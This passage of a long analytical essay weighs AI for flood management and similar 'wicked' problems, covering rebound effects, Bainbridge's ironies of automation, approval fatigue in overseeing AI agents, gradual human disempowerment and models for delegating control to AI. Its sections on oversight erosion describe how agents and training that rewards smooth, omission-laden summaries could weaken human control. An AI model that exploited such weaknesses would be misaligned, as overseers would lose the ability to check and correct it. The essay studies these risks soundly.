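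| Designers can list the possible actions | Each action changes which others are possible |
| An agreed measure shows whether the system worked | People disagree about what counts as success |

An AI system can also distort the data it later learns from. Suppose a program uses past losses to identify the districts most at risk of flooding, the city builds defences there, and losses fall. If engineers retrain the program on the new records without adding data on the defences, it may rate the same districts as safe and recommend spending the maintenance money elsewhere.

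Pérez-Ortiz acknowledges that researchers already work on many of these difficulties, for example with methods that keep learning as conditions change or that weigh several objectives. She objects that researchers mostly treat each difficulty separately. The violated assumptions therefore give reason to expect failures from standard methods, but they do not prove that better methods are impossible.

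She also does not think every environmental problem is wicked. She sorts problems into four classes by whether people understand the causes and whether they agree on the goals, a scheme she adapts from the policy researchers Hisschemöller and Hoppe.

A problem is structured when people understand its causes and agree on the goals, and standard AI methods suit such problems. Her example is turning the turbines of a wind farm to produce the most electricity. Engineers understand the physics well, can measure the output, and can turn a turbine back if a change does not help.

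With other problems, people disagree only about values. Cameras that help rangers catch poachers may work as intended, but they also film local people, some of whom hunt to feed themselves. For these problems, she wants designers to show the trade-offs between several goals instead of merging them into one score. With a third kind of problem, people agree on the goal but do not understand the causes. Nearly everyone wants damaged coral reefs to recover, but nobody can reliably predict how species will respond to a climate with no historical precedent. Here she recommends testing plans against many possible futures.

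Fully wicked, or unstructured, problems combine both difficulties. One example is precision agriculture, which uses sensors and AI to apply water, fertilizer and pesticide only where crops need them. Its long-term effects on soil, wildlife and farm ownership are uncertain, and large agricultural companies, small farmers and ecologists want different things from it, even though it looks like a simple gain in efficiency.

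For such problems, Pérez-Ortiz wants designers to map the surrounding system and write down how the AI system's output is supposed to lead to a better result. They would also compare the AI system with simpler measures and with using no AI at all, and agree in advance on when to withdraw it. She wants AI to help people explore possible futures and opposes leaving the decisions to software. Grisogono also wanted a tool for exploring consequences. They differ mainly over where the danger lies. Grisogono sees it in the decision-maker's limits, while Pérez-Ortiz often sees it in what the designers left out.

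### Local success and wider harm

An AI system can meet its target while the larger problem gets worse. In Pérez-Ortiz's most detailed example, AI helps rangers plan patrols, and its designers judge it by how many poachers it detects. The poachers may adapt by moving elsewhere or arming themselves more heavily. Attacks on rangers then appear to justify more force, which makes nearby villagers trust the rangers less. Meanwhile, the rising number of arrests attracts donors, who may put less money into conservation run by the villagers.

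She makes a similar point about drones that reduce pesticide use. The drones may work on each field, but if only large farms can afford them, they may help those farms displace smaller ones and spread the single-crop farming that requires so much pesticide.

She generalizes from such cases that, in wicked problems, AI optimized for efficiency or another narrow goal is more likely to increase instability than to reduce it. Her examples show that this can happen, but not that it is the more likely outcome, because she chose cases that illustrate harm. Her account of the patrols draws on research into militarized conservation and does not measure what AI added.

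She also cites work that describes technology as a multiplier, speeding up progress where conditions are already favourable and widening gaps where they are not. One piece of evidence is that the US poverty rate has not fallen since 1970 despite decades of digital innovation. This is weak evidence, because the poverty rate depends on many things besides computers and nobody can observe what it would have been without them.

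### The rebound from self-driving cars

The claim is easier to check with numbers in the case of the rebound effect, which occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper or easier to use, so people use more of it. Suppose a car uses 20 per cent less fuel per mile and its owner drives 10 per cent more. Total fuel use is then 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of what it was, a saving of 12 per cent instead of 20. If the owner drives over 25 per cent more, total fuel use rises, which economists call backfire.

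Pérez-Ortiz illustrates the effect with self-driving cars. She reports that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by an average of 21 per cent but raises household travel by 2 to 47 per cent, and that self-driving electric cars may emit about 8 per cent more over their full life than ordinary electric ones. These figures come from two studies, one American and one from Qatar, that used different methods, so they are not steps in a single calculation.

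The range for travel comes from *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019). Taiebat, Stolper and Xu examined how driving varied with its cost among 114,923 US households in a 2017 survey. Households whose fuel cost per mile was 1 per cent lower drove about 0.1 per cent more, and those whose time cost was 1 per cent lower drove about 0.4 per cent more. Time cost is the value people place on the hours they spend travelling, which should fall if they can work or sleep on the way.

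They then assumed that self-driving cars would improve fuel economy by 5 to 20 per cent and cut the time cost by up to 60 per cent. At the upper end of both assumptions, travel is multiplied by about 1.2^0.1 × 0.4^−0.4, or 1.02 × 1.44 = 1.47, an increase of 47 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the saving in time, since the full gain in fuel economy alone would raise travel by only about 2 per cent.

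The range therefore depends on the assumptions used, since nobody had observed these increases in households that owned self-driving cars. The estimates leave out congestion, which might discourage extra trips. They also leave out empty cars and people who currently can't drive, both of which would add to traffic. Taiebat and colleagues say a net rise in energy use is possible, but not that it is likely.

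The emissions figures come from *Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles* (Onat, Mandouri and colleagues, 2023). The table gives the paper's averages for cars charged with electricity from natural gas, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per car.

| Stage | Ordinary electric car | Self-driving electric car | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | 15.71 | 21.96 | +6.25 |
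| Operation | 22.18 | 18.47 | −3.71 |
| Recycling | −6.47 | −6.63 | −0.16 |
| Total | 31.42 | 33.80 | +2.38 |

Total emissions rise by about 8 per cent. Manufacturing emissions rise partly because the cars need extra sensors and computers, but mostly because cars that travel more wear out sooner. Operating emissions fall by 17 per cent in these results, although the study's abstract gives 21.2 per cent, the figure Pérez-Ortiz repeats.

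The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Emissions rose for ten of the twelve combinations of car model and place of manufacture, and fell for the French and American ones. When Onat and colleagues varied their assumptions in 10,000 simulated cases, the average gap widened to about 28 per cent. With solar charging, the gap was about 45 per cent in the main results and about 86 per cent in the simulated cases, although both kinds of car then emitted far less in total. The estimate of extra travel is based on what 330 adults in Qatar said they would do with a technology that few people there had been able to try.

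Other researchers also treat extra traffic as a real risk, but they disagree about how much would be harmful. *The Rebound Effect of Autonomous Vehicles on Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2025), a review of 48 studies, warns of significant increases in driving. In *Automated vehicles and sustainability when considering rebound effects*, Letmathe and Paegert (2025) calculated that traffic in Germany could grow by 34 to 47 per cent without making conditions worse. They considered effects on society and people's time as well as on the environment, so their result does not rule out higher emissions.

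The example partly supports both sides of the wider argument. Taiebat and colleagues used ordinary economics to anticipate a rebound before the cars were in common use, and named possible remedies, such as rewarding shared rides and discouraging empty trips. Whether governments adopt these measures is largely a political matter. But a designer who looked only at fuel per mile would have missed the problem, which took a model of the larger system to reveal.

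### The returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, accepts many of the critics' premises. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a task benefits from a little more intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he writes that extra intelligence may likewise achieve little when something else is scarce.

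He lists five things that can limit its value. Events in the outside world take time, as when an experiment has to wait for cells to grow. Data may be lacking, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do, and physical laws set absolute limits.

However, Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because intelligence can also be used to get around them. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals, or build instruments that supply the missing data. AI could help improve the clinical trial system, or improve the science enough to make some trials unnecessary. In the levee case, AI might not only shorten the year of analysis but also help design cheap houses that survive flooding, which would make the levee less important and the dispute over it easier to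 settle.

Amodei's best evidence comes from the history of biology. CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, is based on part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that they could use it as a general tool. Amodei infers that ingenuity was scarcer than data or equipment, and thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

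That estimate is a personal judgement by someone whose company sells AI. It also concerns an imagined system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and can direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Stephens's blog post *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI as incoherent. Biology is also a favourable case, since almost everyone wants a cure for cancer, while many people oppose a particular levee. Amodei himself says that nuclear power works but has been held back by regulation or misplaced fear.

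Another reply is that improving the tame parts of a wicked problem is worthwhile even if the dispute over goals continues. A wind farm that turns its turbines more efficiently produces more electricity whatever people think of climate policy. People can also use computing to find which disputes matter most. Pérez-Ortiz cites an analysis of Earth4All, a computer model of the world's economy and environment, in which 6 of 21 proposed policies accounted for most of the improvement. The changes with the largest effects concerned energy, inequality and poverty. This result depends on the model being right, and people are deeply divided over all three subjects.

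### Observations that would count against each side

Both Amodei and his critics expect limits other than intelligence to dominate at first, so slow adoption in the early years would not show which of them is right. A better test would compare similar river basins with the same budgets, laws and disputes, some with advanced AI and some without. If damage fell much further in the basins with AI, or their projects finished years earlier, that would count against the view that intelligence is not what is missing. Amodei expects large changes within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, so it would count against him if AI systems clearly surpassed experts at analysis and planning but damage and completion times were still no better ten years later.

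If Hayek is right, local managers with equally good tools will do better than a central system when conditions change unexpectedly. A central system that kept outperforming them through floods, strikes and broken pumps would be strong evidence against him. If local staff regularly had to overrule the system because of facts it had no record of, that would be evidence against central planning by AI, but not against using AI to advise the staff.

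Pérez-Ortiz says her claim is wrong if systems built on planet-centred principles do not reduce rebound effects or leave the larger system more stable than conventional AI does. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose the cases and the measure of stability before they knew the results, since harmful examples are easy to find afterwards. If the planet-centred systems did prevent such harm, that would be evidence against the view that more capable AI is enough without a change in what its designers ask it to do.

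## The case that help turns into dependence and lost control

Hayek and Pérez-Ortiz doubt that a more capable AI system would solve the problem at hand. A separate worry is what happens if it does. Suppose forecasts improve, the dam operator follows them and floods do less damage. After ten years, the operator may no longer be able to run the dam without the AI system, and residents may have lost any influence over how the system runs it, even if it has never malfunctioned or acted against its instructions.

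### Bainbridge on the operator's skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the operator's side of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants in which machinery did the routine work while a person watched and took over when something went wrong. In outline, her argument runs:

1. Engineers automate the work they understand, which leaves people the rare cases that nobody foresaw.
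2. To handle such a case, a person needs skill and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing.
3. People keep up both by doing the routine work, and the machine now does that work.
4. So the more the machine can do, the less ready the person is when it fails.

Suppose a dam has 363 ordinary days and two flood days a year. An operator working by hand makes a bad decision on one ordinary day in 100 and one flood day in five, or about four bad decisions a year. New software makes no mistakes on ordinary days but can't handle floods, so the operator has to take over and, now out of practice, makes a bad decision on half the flood days. The total falls to one bad decision a year, but it comes during a flood, when the operator used to make one only every two and a half years. If a bad decision during a flood does more than about six times the damage of an ordinary one, the software increases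 the total damage.

The claim that routine work maintains skill is the easiest to dispute. An operator who has opened the gates on thousands of calm days has not practised for a flood. Airlines use simulators to train pilots for engine failures, and a dam authority could do something similar, so automation might leave the operator better prepared if it freed time for training. However, the authority would have to pay for the training, which will look like a waste after several years without a failure. AI might also come to handle floods better than any operator, in which case people would no longer have to take over the hard cases, and their lost skill would matter only when the software was not working.

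### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that overseeing an agent means using AI for long periods, which weakens the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the field that reliable oversight requires.

An agent is harder to oversee than an automatic valve. Suppose an agent is preparing a river basin for a storm. It reads the gauges, reschedules releases at three dams, drafts the orders and asks the operator to approve each step. The operator has to prepare the basin and check the agent at the same time, and the agent's log is too long to read before the rain arrives. By the fortieth request, the operator may be approving without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. People are also more likely to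 agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

Training could make this worse, because developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train the next version of a system. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards smooth summaries that leave out the difficulties, and the next overseer has even less information to judge by. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

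Their evidence supports the claim about using AI better than the claim about overseeing it. They cite research from several fields on how skills fade when people rely on automation, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the essay writers were not checking an agent's work, and someone who looks for an agent's mistakes might learn from them. The claim also combines tiredness with lost expertise. Tiredness passes with rest, but expertise may take months to rebuild, and a newcomer who has always used AI may never acquire it.

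Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults. The second reply is more persuasive, because a habit that catches one agent's mistakes may miss its successor's. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept that better explanations and logs would help. But explanations can be wrong, reading them takes attention that is already short, and better screen design doesn't relieve the fatigue of someone who has been approving requests for six hours.

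Their remedies suggest that much of the decline is avoidable. Operators could write down the gate settings they would choose before seeing the agent's. The agent could finish a stage of work and show all its changes together instead of asking for approval forty times. Supervisors could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, move staff between tasks, and regularly have them work without AI. Several of these measures work even after a reviewer's judgement has slipped. If they succeed, the problem is how organizations use agents rather than oversight itself, and Mitchell and colleagues do criticize current practice. But the measures take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Records of how carefully people review can also become a form of workplace surveillance.

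### Gradual disempowerment

A well-rested and well-trained operator would still lose influence if the dam authority stopped needing operators. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to a whole society:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, and create and pass on ideas.
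2. AI gradually comes to do more of this better or more cheaply, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people lose ways of applying pressure, such as strikes.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's defences in the others, as when falling incomes reduce their political influence.
5. So people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system tries to seize power.

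In the river basin, a city protects its riverside district partly because the residents staff its hospitals and pay its taxes. If machines did the residents' work and the city's revenue came from taxing data centres, the city would have more reason to build the levee around the data centres.

Supporters of the argument often point to rentier states, countries whose governments rely on income from oil or another resource instead of their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, before they lose the incentive to do so. But its examples are too simple. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose rulers spend heavily on their citizens while allowing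 them little political say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose income, and it suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country already has.

Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud draws a different comparison in an interview about the paper. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Owning property and holding office therefore do not guarantee lasting power. But the example does not show that rulers can lose power without noticing, since Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war with Parliament and James II was overthrown in 1688.

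### Ownership, votes and protest

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post that its author calls very rough, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income would go to the people who own the machines. AI advisers could invest on their behalf, and if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. The author expects wealth to become more concentrated but to stay in human hands.

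Kulveit replied that shares and taxes protect people only while a state enforces them, so people would have to rely on the institution whose motives are in doubt. The post's author objected that property has always depended on the state. Another participant answered that, unlike workers who lose their savings, pensioners who lose their pensions cannot earn more. Kulveit added that income can belong to someone in name only, as with Britain's tax office, which is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs even though the king does not decide how to spend the money.

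They also disagree about culture. The post's author expects people to keep their influence as paying customers, because they will avoid AI-made films, news and ideologies that harm them. Kulveit answered that culture shapes customers' tastes, and that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence some very rich readers.

The sharpest disagreement is about the leaders of the main governments and AI companies. The post's author asks how these few dozen people could lose power if truthful AI systems were warning them. Kulveit expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry rather than the minister, who often follows the institution more than leads it. One of his co-authors thinks some leaders would knowingly let AI take over after their lifetimes in return for wealth and power while they live. That would put pressure on their rivals to accept similar deals.

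Much of this depends on what people mean by alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want. Kulveit thinks the danger remains even if AI does what its developers want, because AI systems may then serve companies and states better than they serve people. The post's author thinks AI that does what its developers want would be much less worrying. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. But a farmer in the river basin would be little better off losing power to a few dozen people than to machines, since the farmer would have no say over the water either way. The author therefore concedes the part of the argument that matters most for public decisions.

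Its author also worked out a stronger version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People who object to this use AI less, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks.

The post recommends leaving most of the work for later, because a slow danger gives people time to understand it and to use better AI against it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, also expects the remedies to be political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit compares such answers to a shell game, because people worried about the economy count on the state and those worried about the state count on culture, though all three would need people less at the same time. His complaint is fair,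 but if people's economic, political and cultural power support one another, each might keep the others strong as easily as weaken them. Kulveit and colleagues expect decline because AI reduces the need for people in all three areas, so their case is only as strong as the forecast that AI will replace most human work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in this scenario hardly react. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, partly because the European Union's worker protections may help it absorb job losses. He suggests that societies may change abruptly before advanced AI arrives, because people expect it, and calls this a social singularity.

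These are good reasons to doubt a smooth worldwide decline. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and striking writers have leverage only while studios need scripts. Protests like these work best while employers still need the protesters, so his examples give people more reason to act early than to worry less.

### Grisogono's ratchet

Grisogono wants AI's help, but she also thinks it could eventually make people irrelevant. In nature, intelligence and complexity ratchet each other up, but the process usually levels off. She thinks it could now speed up, because people urgently need more intelligence and AI offers a way to produce it without biology. If AI-aided solutions create harder problems, each round will need more AI and leave less for people to do.

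Solutions do not always create harder problems. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and no harder problem replaced it. The ratchet argument is most convincing when a solution provokes an opponent, as in her example of armies and mines, or moves the harm elsewhere, as a levee does.

She gives two reasons for cautious optimism. One is that wicked problems are hard largely because so many parties can veto a plan, and AI could model those parties and find ways to win them over. This might get a levee built, but it does not answer the worry about irrelevance, because residents have less control when an AI system steers them into agreement than when they can refuse. The levee's opponents could also use AI to organize resistance, and the dispute would then continue with both sides better equipped.

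Her other reason is that short-sighted fixes have driven most of the ratchet so far, and AI could foresee their wider and later effects. This is a good answer for problems that don't involve an opponent. In Moro, a team that had foreseen the falling groundwater could have drilled fewer wells. The answer is weaker in a contest, because when an army gets better at predicting its opponents' next mine, the opponents can improve too. Even where foresight makes problems milder, it does not give people a larger part in solving them.

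Grisogono also argues that declining the technology would not avoid harm, because existing problems would keep getting worse and opponents might acquire the capabilities that others had turned down. This is a strong argument against one country giving up AI alone, but a weaker one against an agreement among many countries. Such agreements can be fragile, though. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have since withdrawn. Governments could also accept AI only in part, for example by using it to forecast floods while denying it the almost unrestricted access to the outside world that Grisogono wants for her system.

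Her reasons for keeping people in charge offer only limited reassurance. She says that people need to build trust in the system, that it has to learn what officials know but have never written down, and that people may not want to be excluded. Only the last reason would still apply once people trust the system and it has learned what the officials know.

### How specialists rank overreliance

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to judge 24 AI risks over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what others have written and can then change their answers.

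The five risks that the experts rated most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, and false information. Overreliance was not among them. The experts estimated that if current practices continue, dangerous capabilities have a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical safeguards, they put the chance above 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for only five. Overreliance was not one of those five, so its chance of causing a catastrophe was put at between 5 and 10 per cent.

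These figures are averages of opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they are not calibrated real-world frequencies. The five-year limit also makes slow harms look less serious than sudden ones. Two of the top five risks, competition and centralization of power, are central to the dispute over gradual disempowerment, so an expert could worry a lot about that scenario and still rate overreliance lower. The experts judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable. They held developers, governments and other rule-makers most responsible for reducing the risks, so the people most likely to become dependent on AI have little control over how it is built.

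### When dependence does harm

People have long depended on tools, often to their benefit, so dependence on AI is not in itself an objection to using it. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and much of it would flood without dikes and pumps. Few people today could grow their own food or find their way across an ocean as their ancestors did, and most are better off for it.

The Dutch pumps are fairly safe to depend on. When a pump stops, people can see the water rise, and engineers know how to repair or replace the pump. Residents also help elect the boards that manage the water. Dependence becomes harmful when people cannot tell that the tool has gone wrong, when nobody can take over in time, or when those who control it can ignore those who rely on it.

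AI used for flood management could be safe in some of these respects but not others. River gauge readings show within a day or so that a forecast was wrong, but bad advice about where to build houses may go unnoticed for 30 years. A dam authority can check whether its staff could take over by having them run the dam without the software one day a month. No similar drill shows whether a government would still listen to its residents if it no longer needed their work or taxes.

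## The case for letting AI decide

Bainbridge, Mitchell and Kulveit all treat people's role in decisions as worth protecting. Supporters of delegation answer that this depends on whether people or the software have better judgment. If the software at a dam makes fewer mistakes than the operator, an operator who can overrule it may add more mistakes than they remove. On this view, augmentation is at most a stage on the way to delegation. People work alongside the software while it is worse than they are, or while they are learning how good it is, and then they should let it decide.

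### Clinical and statistical prediction

The oldest evidence comes from a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, a specialist weighs the facts of the case in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula derived from past cases combines the same facts.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the comparison between statistical scores and expert judgment back to Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age and whether he had held a job, and gave him a point for each favourable one. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of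 1,000 men.

| Who made the prediction | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score roughly equalled the better psychiatrist in each column. It also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later reviews found the same pattern in many fields. Recht reports that a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues compared formulas with specialists on 136 predictions. Formulas were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, specialists were clearly better in under 6 per cent, and the rest were close. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, statistics did better in 52 per cent, specialists did better in 10 per cent, and the two were about even in 38 per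 cent. Formulas often only tied with specialists, but a tie is still a reason to delegate if the formula is cheaper.

### Why a consistent rule beats an inconsistent expert

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 80 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts good behaviour for all 100 is right 80 times. A psychologist knows the same figures but has a bad feeling about 20 of the men and predicts that they will reoffend. If those feelings are no better than chance, the psychologist is right about 64 of the 80 men they trust and 4 of the 20 they don't, or 68 in all. Making these exceptions is more accurate than following the rule only if more than half of those 20 men reoffend.

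Recht shows that this holds generally. If both sides have the same data and the judge looks only at average results, the best prediction for any group of identical cases depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A formula that tracks past rates will be hard to beat as long as the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the way people score predictions determines which method is best.

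The usual objection is that an expert notices things the formula leaves out. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. Meehl accepted this, but replied that people should also track how often experts are right when they claim to spot an exception, and ignore those experts if they are wrong more often than the formula.

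Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data, and he thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht adds that formulas go out of date as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well.

These conditions exclude much of what makes a problem wicked. They fit a decision like whether to open a gate by one notch, which has a few possible answers and a quick result, but not one like where to build a levee.

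### From better predictions to delegation

The studies Meehl collected compared experts and formulas working separately, so they do not show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and can overrule it. Later research on this question is mixed. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although they gained from working together where the AI was not the stronger partner.

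*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when advice helps. The benefit of advice is the value of what the AI adds to a person's own knowledge, minus the harm the person does by combining the two badly. The mistake the paper studies is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an operator who thought a flood as likely as not reads a gauge and becomes 80 per cent sure, which is odds of 4 to 1. The software also reports 80 per cent, but it has read the same gauge, so it adds nothing. An operator who treats its report as an independent opinion multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and becomes 94 per cent sure.

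Whether an AI should advise a person or decide alone depends on how good the AI is and how much of its information the person already has. If the two share little information, advice helps at first, but as the AI improves, it does better alone. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI's advice makes the person's decisions worse, a better AI's advice improves them, and a very good AI should decide by itself. If they share nearly everything, advice is never worthwhile, and control should pass directly from the person to the AI once the AI is good enough.

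All three paths end in delegation, but only because the model assumes that AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it. A different procedure might help them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that people are not good enough at telling good AI advice from bad and, overall, follow it too little. Accuracy rose when the person and the AI decided independently and a tiebreaker settled their disagreements. Some of the failures that supporters of delegation blame on people may therefore come from showing them the AI's answer first.

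Even a very accurate system may need some human decisions, because people learn to exploit a fixed rule. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) models a decision-maker who depends on reports from someone with a stake in the result. To guard against the worst case, the decision-maker should always keep some chance, however small, that a person steps in. A flood authority that paid compensation by formula could apply this by having a person decide a few randomly chosen claims.

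### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is delegating some medical decisions to AI. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs. Patients answer a chatbot's questions, and the system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

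Margaret Busse, the official whose department runs the pilot, argues that automating routine renewals could lower costs and leave clinicians more time for difficult cases, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that he thinks the system will be "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

The early results cannot support a claim like that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. Agreement also cannot show that a machine is better than a doctor, since either could have been wrong where they differed. Meehl's test would require following the patients to see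 whose decisions turned out better.

KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal by the system, but that Doctronic expected this to end soon. By October, the experiment had grown to include pilots by three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

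### What a second look costs

People can decide case by case whether someone should check each of an AI's decisions. Checking is worthwhile if the harm from the errors the person would catch outweighs the person's time, the delay and the harm from wrongly overruling good decisions.

In this invented example, a dam operator reviews each gate change that the software proposes. The operator catches half of the software's errors and overrules 1 per cent of its correct decisions. On an ordinary day, an error by the software costs €10,000 and overruling a correct decision costs €2,000. In an emergency, an error costs €5 million and overruling a correct decision costs €500,000. The table gives the average per decision, to the nearest €10.

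| | Ordinary day, software wrong 2% of the time | Ordinary day, software wrong 0.4% of the time | Emergency, software wrong 0.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented by catching errors | €100 | €20 | €10,000 |
| Operator's time | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| Delay | €10 | €10 | €4,000 |
| Loss from wrongful overruling | €20 | €20 | €4,980 |
| Net gain from review | €50 | −€30 | €1,000 |

As the software improves, the operator has fewer errors to catch but still takes time and makes mistakes, so on ordinary days review starts to cost more than it saves. In an emergency, review is still worthwhile because errors are so expensive, but if the delay cost more than €5,000, the authority would do better to let the software act at once. At the same dam, the authority could therefore let the software make routine changes and have a person review emergency ones, or do the reverse if the water rises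 too quickly for anyone to check.

The calculation needs an agreed price for every loss, which a wicked problem lacks. It also treats each error as independent of the last.

### When one mistake leads to another

AI agents often make mistakes in clusters. An agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result then leads to another mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) bases its model of delegation on this pattern.

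In the model, control of a project switches between two modes. In the human-directed mode, a person chooses what to do, with suggestions from the AI, and decides how much effort to spend on checking. In the autonomous mode, the AI acts with only a small automatic safeguard. The optimal policy is the one that gives the best project after subtracting penalties for running it, checking, instability and each switch between modes.

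The rate of incidents is a fixed baseline plus a contribution from each past incident that fades with time. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 incidents an hour and each incident adds 0.4, an effect that halves every hour. The rate is 0.5 just after an incident and falls to 0.2 after two quiet hours. Each incident directly causes about 0.6 more on average, or about 1.4 counting the further incidents that those cause.

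A recent run of incidents therefore makes human takeover more urgent, even if the project still looks healthy, while a quiet spell makes handing control back more attractive. The policy sets a rate of switching rather than a fixed threshold, so the exact moment of a switch is random. At a rate of two an hour, a person takes over after 30 minutes on average, with a 39 per cent chance of doing so in the first 15. Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may need an immediate override, which their model does not include.

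In simulations, the learned policy scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. How long people held control depended heavily on the settings. In runs that started with the AI in charge, people held control 46 per cent of the time at the standard clustering strength, under 1 per cent at half that strength and 74 per cent at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed penalty for human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut people's share of the time from 76 to 14 per cent. Higher penalties for switching tended to keep control with whoever had it at the start.

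The evidence that incidents cluster is stronger than the evidence that human checking prevents the clusters. Yan and colleagues found that knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in two sets of records from AI agents, one of 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents and the other of 9,017 decisions with 270 failures. They call these analyses exploratory. Their model assumes that human checking stops one incident from leading to others, but they did not test this on real projects. It also assumes that the supervisor notices incidents promptly, that checking does not change how serious they are, and that the AI stays the same.

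The model also treats the person as costly but reliable. If Bainbridge is right, someone who takes back control only after a run of failures will be out of practice. Even with these favourable assumptions, the best policy keeps control reversible, so the model supports temporary delegation more than permanent delegation.

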